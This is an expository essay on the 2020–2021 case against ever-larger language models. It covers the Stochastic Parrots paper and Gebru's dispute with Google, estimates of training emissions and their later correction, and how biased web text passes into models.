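# The 2020–2021 case against ever-larger language models on grounds of harm

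## Language models in 2020 and the people who objected to their growth

A language model is a computer system that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or following text. Between late 2018 and early 2021, the largest models grew from a few hundred million adjustable numbers to more than a trillion. Some researchers in AI ethics (the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and societies) argued that laboratories should address the problems with this growth before going further. They were concerned about the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets so large that nobody knows what is in them. The best-known version of the argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which appeared about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

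### What a language model is

Bender and colleagues use the term "language model" for any system that learns by predicting strings of text. Some models take in a passage and estimate the probability of each possible next token, which can be a character, a word or part of a word. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" almost none. To write, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats. Other models fill gaps in a passage. Google's researchers trained their model BERT by hiding some of the words and having it predict them from the words on both sides. *BERT* (2018) reports that the training text contained about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

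The model's parameters are the numbers that turn an input into these probabilities. During training, the software compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this over billions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about France. The model learns its abilities from its training data, and it can learn the data's faults in the same way.

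Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and from the early 1980s engineers built them into systems for speech recognition and translation, where they helped to choose between candidate sentences. Bender and colleagues recount that adding parameters to the LSTM, a type of neural network common in the 2010s, brought no noticeable gain. But the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept improving as engineers gave it more parameters and more text.

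### Why laboratories made them larger

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI put numbers on that improvement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so that lower is better. As long as neither text nor computing power ran short, the loss L followed a simple curve in the number of parameters N:

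L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a small but predictable cut of 5%. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. An increase of that size should cut the loss by about 30%, according to the formula.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of text and of computing power. They also calculated that laboratories should use extra computing power mainly to train larger models. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory should make the model about five times larger and use not quite twice as much text. They expected the curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it yet. A laboratory could now forecast roughly how well a model would predict text before paying to train it.

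OpenAI acted on the forecast within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that the loss followed the predicted curve, with small deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. Useful skills came with the lower loss. Given a few worked examples of a task in its input, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, other researchers had observed that doubling model size gained only 1.5%, and had concluded that growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3, given examples, scored 86.4%, where the previous best was 68.0%. The paper also discussed misuse, bias and energy use.

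Many people in the field expected language models to keep improving as they grew. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several thought the gains would continue in much larger models.

Bender and colleagues list twelve models in a table of their own, from which these seven give the trend:

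| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| GShard | Google | 600 billion | not given |
| Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to GPT-3, the number of parameters increased about 500-fold and the amount of text about 36-fold. The 570 GB figure for GPT-3 covers only its filtered portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to made up roughly 40% of the text processed in training. Switch-C has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it does not need nine times the computation. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) split parts of the network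 into many "experts" and sent each token to just one of them, so that the number of parameters could rise while the computation per token stayed the same. They cite the OpenAI scaling result as their reason for wanting more parameters.

The table also lists exceptions to the trend, such as DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this work on shrinking models but point out that it still depends on large amounts of text and computation.

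### The authors and how they came to write the paper

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Most of what the public knows about the paper's origin comes from the journalist Tom Simonite, especially his 2021 WIRED article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

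Gebru was already well known for work on biased data. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women, apparently because the photographs developers scrape from the web overrepresent men and white people. Gebru had earlier worked as an electrical engineer at Apple, where every component came with a standard data sheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets* she and her collaborators proposed the same for training data. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven others introduced Model Cards, short statements of the conditions under which a model works well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them.

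Bender had argued with Alexander Koller that a system given only the form of language, and not what the words refer to, cannot learn meaning from it. The new paper's discussion of energy use relies on a 2019 study in which Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from training several models. The paper surveys other people's findings to make an argument and contains no experiments.

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that forty Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, and that nobody had invited their team. The same month Gebru wrote to Bender to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of these systems. Bender had not, and the two agreed to write something together. Bender brought in McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Google team, for a total of seven authors. In October they submitted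 a draft to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main academic meeting on such ethical questions.

### The dispute at Google

Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine had used BERT to help with long queries since 2019. Its managers knew about the draft early on. When Gebru mentioned it in October 2020 to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

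On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections from a document that he had orders not to give her. Simonite reports, from Gebru's account and notes, that the unnamed critics found the paper casual and too bleak, and said Google had engineered its products to avoid the pitfalls it described. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she answered with a six-page document and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

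On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave after helping her team through the transition. In the other, sent to an internal list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the email to the list as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

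Google says Gebru resigned. Dean wrote to staff that she had set conditions for staying, that the company would not meet them, and that it accepted her decision to leave. His email and hers to the internal list both appear in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru says Google fired her. VentureBeat reported that she denied ever having offered to resign, and she said publicly that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. Both sides agree that she named conditions and spoke of leaving. They disagree on whether that amounts to a resignation when the conditions and the date were still open and Google picked the date.

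Dean and Gebru also gave different accounts of the review. Dean complained that the authors had given one day's notice when Google requires two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had asked more than thirty researchers for comments and had alerted the public relations and policy staff two months earlier, before starting. Dean conceded in his email that someone at Google had approved the submission. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased. A reporter who obtained the draft was less critical in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), noting that the draft's 128 references included several on cheaper models and on measuring bias, though the authors judged such efforts insufficient. Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a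 Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest letter. Mitchell had written a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents that she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February 2021. In a statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, but not for the decision about the paper.

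The conference's reviewers had by then accepted the paper, and the authors presented it on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). The published version lists four names, with Mitchell's given as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note in the paper, an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names. The authors also kept revising the paper after Gebru's departure, since the last row of their table is Switch-C, which dates from January 2021, a month after she left.

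### The argument in five steps

The paper covers a good deal of ground, including a complaint that the race for benchmark scores draws researchers away from other approaches to language. Its main line is this:

1. Training very large models takes a great deal of energy and money (one estimate that the authors cite is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for an unusually costly procedure). The people whom climate change hits first are among the least likely to benefit from the models.
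2. Text from the web overrepresents the young, the well-off and the socially dominant, however much of it a laboratory collects. A model trained on it takes over their outlook, along with stereotypes and abuse.
3. Developers have gathered more text than they can describe. Without a record of what a dataset contains, nobody can trace a harm to its source or hold anyone to account for it.
4. Readers take fluent text to mean something, and to have someone behind it. The model has only combined word sequences by probability, hence the authors' phrase "stochastic parrot", and the biases from step 2 reach people in this convincing form.
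5. Researchers should therefore weigh these costs before they build anything larger, and should consider whether they need a larger model at all.

Two terms from the wider debate about risky technologies help in judging a demand like the one in step 5. The precautionary principle is the idea that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it may fall on those who build a technology or on those who object to it. In 2020 a laboratory needed nobody's permission to train a larger model, so in practice the burden fell on the objectors.

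## The environmental cost of training and who bears it

The figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first step of the argument came from a calculation, not a measurement. People outside a laboratory rarely know how much electricity it uses, so they estimate it from what the laboratory has published about its hardware and training times. The arithmetic is simple, but people have disagreed about the numbers that go into it.

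### How to calculate the emissions of a training run

Laboratories train language models on large numbers of specialised chips, either graphics processors (GPUs) or chips designed for the purpose, such as Google's TPUs. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, use two formulas:

Energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

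Emissions (tonnes) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg per kWh) ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the part that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and power losses add half as much again. The US average in 2020 was 1.59, while the big cloud companies' data centres were close to 1.1. Carbon intensity depends on how the local grid generates its electricity. Emissions are given in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which also covers methane and other greenhouse gases.

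For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues assumed 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days. OpenAI told them that each GPU drew 330 watts on average and that the data centre's PUE was 1.10. These figures give about 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh). OpenAI had trained the model in a Microsoft data centre, so Patterson and colleagues estimated its emissions using the average carbon intensity of US electricity, 0.429 kg per kWh, and got 552 tonnes. The same training run would have emitted about 100 tonnes at Google's data centre in Iowa, where the carbon intensity was 0.080 kg per kWh after subtracting the wind power that Google buys on the same grid.

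### The estimate of 284 tonnes

Bender and colleagues used a two-year-old estimate from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Strubell and colleagues wanted to show researchers in natural language processing the financial cost and carbon emissions of their models. They ran several well-known models on their own GPUs for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had published. They then multiplied the result by 1.58, an average power usage effectiveness (PUE), to account for data-centre overhead such as cooling, and converted the energy to emissions using the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

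Most of the emissions Strubell and colleagues estimated were modest. They put training the larger version of the original Transformer at 87 kg of CO2e and training the smaller version of BERT at about 650 kg, which they compared to a flight across America. Their estimate was far higher, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), for a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used the search to improve the Transformer, and the resulting design, the Evolved Transformer, raised the best score on an English-to-German translation test by 0.1 points.

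"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" also reports emissions from an earlier project by the same researchers, based on its logs. One training run of the finished system emitted about 18 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 4,789 training jobs the team ran over six months to develop it emitted roughly 36 tonnes in total, or 2,000 times as much. Published training times usually cover only the final run, so they leave out this development work.

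Bender and colleagues compared the 284 tonnes with the roughly 5 tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year. By those figures, the procedure emitted as much as one person does in about 57 years. They mentioned that it included an architecture search, but a reader could easily mistake the total for the emissions from normal training, which the study that produced the 284-tonne figure had estimated at 87 kg for the same model.

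*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the other main source Bender and colleagues used on the subject, was less about carbon than about what researchers get credit for. It used the term "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using more computing power. The computation needed for a result grows in proportion to the product of the computation needed to process one example, the number of examples, and the number of experiments. Increasing any of these brings diminishing returns, so a steady gain in accuracy takes an exponentially larger model. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed at accuracy. Only 10% of the papers at one conference and 20% at another argued for a new result on efficiency. Bender and colleagues reported this more strongly than the source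 does, writing that none of the papers had efficiency as a primary contribution.

Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI valuable but too dominant, and did not ask anyone to stop doing it. They proposed that reviewers judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy, so that an undergraduate with a laptop could still do publishable work. A later review, also called *Green AI* (2025), says most of the field still starts from their definition. The proposal survived what happened next because it does not depend on any particular estimate of emissions.

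### Google's correction

In April 2021, a month after the conference, Patterson and colleagues published their own estimate of the search's emissions. They estimated 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 88 times lower than the earlier figure.

The larger error in Strubell and colleagues' emissions estimate came from misreading how Google had searched for a model design. They assumed that Google's researchers had tested candidate designs at full size. To save time and money, the researchers had used a smaller model, which needed 2.3 times less computation per training step, and processed an eighth as much text in each step. Correcting this alone makes the estimate 18.7 times lower, at about 15 tonnes. The remaining difference, a factor of about five, comes from the hardware and the data centre. Strubell and colleagues had modelled ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, whereas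 Google had used its own TPUs, which did 3.3 times as much work per watt, in a building with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.10.

Patterson and colleagues accepted that the mistake was understandable. The details were scattered across the original publication, and Strubell and colleagues had left the power draw of Google's TPUs blank in their table because Google had not published it.

They also objected to how others had used the number. A laboratory runs an architecture search once, and anyone can then train the resulting design many times. When Google trained Meena, a chatbot, on the Evolved Transformer, it emitted about 48 tonnes less than it would have with the ordinary Transformer, a saving 15 times as large as the search's emissions. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) counted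 more than 1,000 papers that cited the 2019 study for the carbon emissions of machine learning. Some had mistaken the search's emissions for those of training the model it found, which were only 2.4 kg, and so overstated them about 120,000 times. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) still use the old figure in *Position*, a conference paper on the risks of training models on machine-written text, where they repeat that an architecture search emits as much as an average person does in 60 years.

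Everyone involved had some stake in the answer. Most of the people who wrote the correction worked for Google, including the three researchers who had carried out the search. Jeff Dean, another co-author, had faulted the draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper four months earlier for ignoring work on efficiency. The group recommended training on efficient chips in efficient cloud data centres, and Google rents out its TPUs and space in its data centres. On the other side, Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over Stochastic Parrots. Strubell and colleagues were academics who recommended that governments pay for shared computers for academics. Schwartz and his co-authors did their work at the Allen Institute for AI, which had made Green AI one of its research themes.

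Like other readers, I would discount a company's statement about its own emissions, but most of this correction does not depend on trusting the company.

 Anyone can check the factor of 18.7 against the published description of the search. Only the remaining factor of five relies on Google's own measurements. Strubell also helped with the Google paper, and it was partly at her suggestion that it covers the five large models in this table, where emissions are before any deduction for clean-energy purchases:

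| Training run | Parameters | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 64 million per candidate | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 | 96 |
| GShard | 619 billion | 24 | 4.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 179 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |

The correction removes the most striking number in this part of the Stochastic Parrots paper. The search emitted about as much as an average person does in eight months, not 57 years. That makes it a bad example, but the problem was real. GPT-3, the kind of model Bender and colleagues were worried about, emitted nearly twice as much as the mistaken estimate, or about 110 years of one person's emissions (last row of the table).

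The table gives less support to another of their claims, that environmental impact scales with model size. Training Meena took almost ten times as much energy as training GShard, which has over 200 times as many parameters but uses only a small fraction of them on each token. Size predicts energy use reasonably well among models of similar design that process similar amounts of text, and poorly otherwise. Schwartz and colleagues had already rejected the parameter count as a measure of efficiency for much the same reason, and preferred to count arithmetic operations. Patterson and colleagues thought this count was unreliable too, because fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes thousands of times more energy than a single operation on it.

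Patterson and colleagues compare the 552 tonnes emitted in training the model to three return flights of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Training took about 0.012% of the energy that Microsoft used in 2020. These figures somewhat understate the model's footprint because they leave out trial runs and the manufacture of the chips. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be small next to most industrial activities, so in 2021 the case for worrying about emissions depended on their future growth.

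### The fairness claim

Bender and colleagues also objected to how the benefits and environmental harms of large models were distributed. They asked whether it is fair that residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people in Sudan whom floods had recently affected, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

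The fairness claim does not depend on how large the emissions are. If one group benefits from an activity and another is harmed by it without compensation or consent, the second group has a complaint even when the harm is slight. The error about the architecture search therefore does not refute the claim.

The strength of the environmental case against building larger models depends a good deal on how large the emissions are. Training GPT-3 produced about one part in 60 million of a year's global carbon dioxide emissions. The same complaint applies to almost everything people in rich countries do with energy, including research. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the flights to two major machine learning conferences in 2019 had 10 to 100 times the climate impact of training all the models in their paper. Singling out language models requires showing either that their emissions are unusually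 large or that their benefits are unusually narrow.

Patterson and colleagues challenged the idea that large models can only serve the privileged. GShard, one of the five models they studied, translates 100 languages into English, and it improved on earlier systems more for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, than for Spanish. They said Google's large translation models already handled billions of queries a year for each of a group of less-resourced languages that together have 2 billion speakers. This is a good reply to that idea but a weaker one to the original question, which was about English models. Training GShard also used by far the least energy of the five, and only 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English.

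The claim also supports a different remedy from the one proposed alongside it. If the unfairness lies in who benefits, laboratories could reduce it by building good models for Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic, but this would increase emissions. Bender and colleagues would probably answer that such models can be built on a small scale. They praise Masakhane, a project in which African researchers and speakers develop translation systems for their own languages without terabytes of text. Still, limiting the size of English models would do little for flood victims in Sudan unless it prevented substantial emissions.

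The second kind of unfairness in these papers is financial, and running every data centre on wind power would not remove it. Strubell and colleagues argued that expensive training shuts academics out and concentrates research in a few companies. Patterson and colleagues agreed that the expense puts this kind of research beyond many people's reach.

The best defence of the climate argument is that it concerned a practice, not a single training run. Bender and colleagues wrote of "training and deploying ever larger" models, and the emissions from doing so repeatedly can add up to a great deal. Whether they have depends on what happened after 2021.

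### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade. They attached a condition, that everyone in the field adopt four practices:

- More efficient model designs, which cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10.
- Chips made for machine learning, which do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt.
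- Cloud data centres, which cut energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2.
- Locations with cleaner electricity, which cut emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

Their main evidence was that a laboratory could match the quality of the 2017 Transformer in 2021 with 83 times less energy and 747 times lower emissions. They also cited GLaM, a 2021 Google model that outperformed GPT-3 with 2.8 times less energy and about 14 times lower emissions. They measured machine learning's share of Google's electricity during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and found it was between 10% and 15% each time.

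Efficiency gains let laboratories repeat old results with less energy, but laboratories mostly use the savings to get better results. Although machine learning's share of Google's energy use held steady, Google's total use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so the energy used for machine learning was probably rising too.

Early independent evidence was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within each type of task, and the emissions of translation models had fallen since 2019. A larger study, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025), estimated the training energy of 234 notable models and found exponential growth from 2013 to 2025. Chips became far more efficient in that time, but the models trained on the most efficient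 chips used the most energy. Emissions still rose when the researchers assumed that electricity had become 25% cleaner every year since 2019.

They see this as consistent with a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people then do so much more of it that the savings disappear. The data show a correlation, which cannot prove that efficiency caused the growth. Laboratories might have trained larger models anyway, at even greater cost.

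Morand and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 32.8 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times as much as GPT-3. They put its emissions at about 15,000 tonnes, as much as 3,000 average people emit in a year. Manufacturing the hardware accounts for 3,300 tonnes of that total. The figures are rough because the researchers took GPT-4's training time from a public database and assumed the average US electricity mix. For another model, BLOOM, the same method gave 220 tonnes, while published estimates were 50 to 80. But errors of that size are too small to change a trend that spans several orders of magnitude.

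Google is a fair test of the forecast because it already followed the four practices. Its parent company, Alphabet, used 44.0 TWh of energy in 2025, almost three times Google's total for 2020 (Ernst & Young, *Independent Accountants' Review Report*). Google's electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025 alone, while its operational emissions fell by 2% and its supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, according to its chief sustainability officer (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*).

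Reported emissions can fall while electricity use jumps because of how companies count them. Alphabet's electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, based on the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply it. The figure drops to 2.8 million after the company subtracts the clean energy it has bought under contract. The lower figure reflects the company's help in financing wind and solar farms, but the higher one is closer to what the power stations on those grids emitted.

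Microsoft's electricity use rose from 10.8 TWh in the 2020 financial year to 37.0 TWh in 2025, and its total emissions rose from 13.1 to 21.1 million tonnes, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). In 2025 it used 24% more electricity than the year before, but its emissions from electricity after clean-energy purchases rose tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes. Microsoft had stopped buying short-term clean-energy certificates. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that the company prefers to put money into new carbon-free supply and accepts that its reported emissions will look worse for a time.

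Neither company says how much of its electricity goes to training, or even to AI, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. The forecast runs to 2030, but the evidence so far is against it. Efficiency has improved about as quickly as Patterson and colleagues expected, but demand has grown faster. They had found it reassuring that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, despite doing several times as much computing. Consumption is now growing much faster. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that consumption in those built for AI rose by 50%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a total of 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

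### Training compared with use

Much of this growth comes from inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. Bender and colleagues remarked in passing that inference might come to far outweigh training. Patterson and colleagues agreed, citing estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference already made up 80% to 90% of machine learning work. They concentrated on training because it is easier to measure.

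In 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. GPT-3's training took 1,287 MWh, roughly as much energy as 5.4 billion such requests. A service that answers a billion requests a day would use that much in about five and a half days. Matching the estimate for GPT-4's training would take it about four and a half months.

This comparison is only illustrative, because it sets the training of a 2020 model against requests to a different company's model five years later, on much better hardware. Google cautions that the energy per request will change as models and users' habits do, and that nobody has independently verified its estimates. The median is also a poor guide to heavy users' consumption. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that making videos, long reasoning and work by AI agents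 can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If each request used a thousand times 0.24 watt-hours, 5.4 million requests would use as much energy as training GPT-3.

If most of a model's energy goes to use, a limit on training could raise the total. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which training takes 10% of a model's lifetime energy and inference 90%. If doubling the training energy cuts the inference energy by 20%, the total falls by 8%. Bender and colleagues also noted that a model that takes a lot of energy to train may be the better choice if it takes little to run. The environmental case from 2021 has therefore become stronger, but it now applies mainly to how many data centres the world builds and how they get their power, and only partly to the size of any one model.

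The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of what the electricity sector will emit. Emissions on that scale give the fairness claim some practical importance. But the benefits have spread too, since the large AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier.

Some of the costs also fall on people who live much nearer the data centres than Maldivians do. The IEA warns that new data centres can raise electricity prices for other customers where supply is scarce, depending on how regulators divide the cost of new lines and power stations. Developers in the United States who cannot wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants, and Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on gas, in Texas and West Virginia.

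## How web text passes bias to a model, and whether larger models are worse

The argument's second step was that web text overrepresents what Bender and colleagues call the hegemonic viewpoint, the outlook of socially dominant groups. They argue that less powerful people drop out at each of four stages between going online and appearing in a dataset, and that a larger dataset built the same way repeats the loss.

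### Who drops out on the way to a training set

Web text is skewed first by who has internet access. Young people and people in rich countries write more than their share of it, and the sites that supply training text draw on an even narrower group. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys have found that 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls.

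Harassment then drives some people off the sites. Bender and colleagues cite research that found several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. When the targets of abuse leave or go quiet, the people who still post set the tone, and the site becomes even less welcoming.

Some of those who leave start their own sites, but crawlers may miss these sites. Crawlers are programs that collect pages by following links, so they tend to find pages that many others link to. Older people in Britain and the United States have blogged about age discrimination, and crawlers are less likely to reach such blogs than better-connected ones.

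Developers then filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl pages that most resembled text it already trusted, including pages linked from Reddit, and so passed the earlier skew on to the new model. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, used to train Switch-C, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most are about sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter also discards pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another. Jesse Dodge and colleagues confirmed this when they later audited the corpus. The remaining text has fewer passages in which marginalised people describe themselves favourably or reclaim a slur.

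Bender and colleagues concluded from this that in American and British English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. The four stages make this plausible for some views, but none of the figures measures anyone's views. The Reddit survey describes the people who picked the links, but other people wrote most of the linked pages. Young people are also not more prejudiced than older people on every subject.

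### Value lock

Training text also becomes outdated as social movements change the words people use and how they recount events. A model trained on older text keeps producing the older versions, a risk that Bender and colleagues call value lock. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and revised articles on earlier cases. A model trained before the revisions would have learned from the less complete accounts. Movements that the press ignores may not appear in the data at all, and the press tends to ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones.

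*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that even a large company probably couldn't afford to retrain its models often enough to keep up with changing norms. This now looks too pessimistic. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, notes that companies typically release commercial models several months to a year apart, but that norms can change faster than that. Disclosures about sexual harassment in the American entertainment industry began to spread in October 2017, and by the end of the following February state legislators had introduced 40 pieces of legislation on the subject. Frequent releases shorten the lag, at least for people who use the newest model. They do less to address the other concern, that a few months of new writing can get lost in a very large amount of old writing.

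### The experiments of 2020 and early 2021

The paper's evidence that models pick up bias came from other researchers' experiments. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how readily models produce abusive text. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had each of five models continue the first half 25 times. Perspective, a commercial tool for moderating online comments, scored every passage from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion. When the first half was harmless, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing at least one continuation, out of 25, that scored 0.5 or more.

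A 50% chance of toxic output over 25 attempts is compatible with a rate of only about 3% per attempt. The researchers had also picked sentences so that half were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves, which served as prompts, were toxic. So more than a third of the 77,000 "harmless" prompts were the openings of offensive sentences. Even so, a writing assistant that produced abusive text about once in every thirty attempts would be unacceptable.

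Gehman and colleagues' results also bear on size, though Bender and colleagues did not mention this. The smallest version of GPT-2 has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and its figure was 48%. GPT-1, which is about the same size as that version of GPT-2, did worse than either at 60%. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on books that contained a good deal of toxic text, whereas it had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. The training text seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, its figure fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of rude words lowered it only to 43%.

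"RealToxicityPrompts" also used Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, to score training text. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set as toxic, and 2.1% of those in a public imitation of it. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's documents had been linked in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or restricted, including 4,000 from one called WhiteRights. Other research had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of online content was abusive, so GPT-2's text was somewhat worse than the web as a whole. This was true even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive communities.

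In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained violence. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", the share was about 15%. Asked to complete an analogy, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time, while the worst match they report for "Jewish", "money", came up 5% of the time. The weapons and settings varied across completions, so the model was not repeating a few memorised headlines. Putting a favourable sentence in front of the prompt, such as one calling Muslims hard-working, reduced the violent share, to 20% with the best six adjectives.

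Abid and colleagues identified violent completions by searching for keywords, including inside longer words. One keyword was "ax", so a completion about a taxi could have counted as violent. But such mistakes would affect the results for every religion, and they cannot explain a gap of fifty points.

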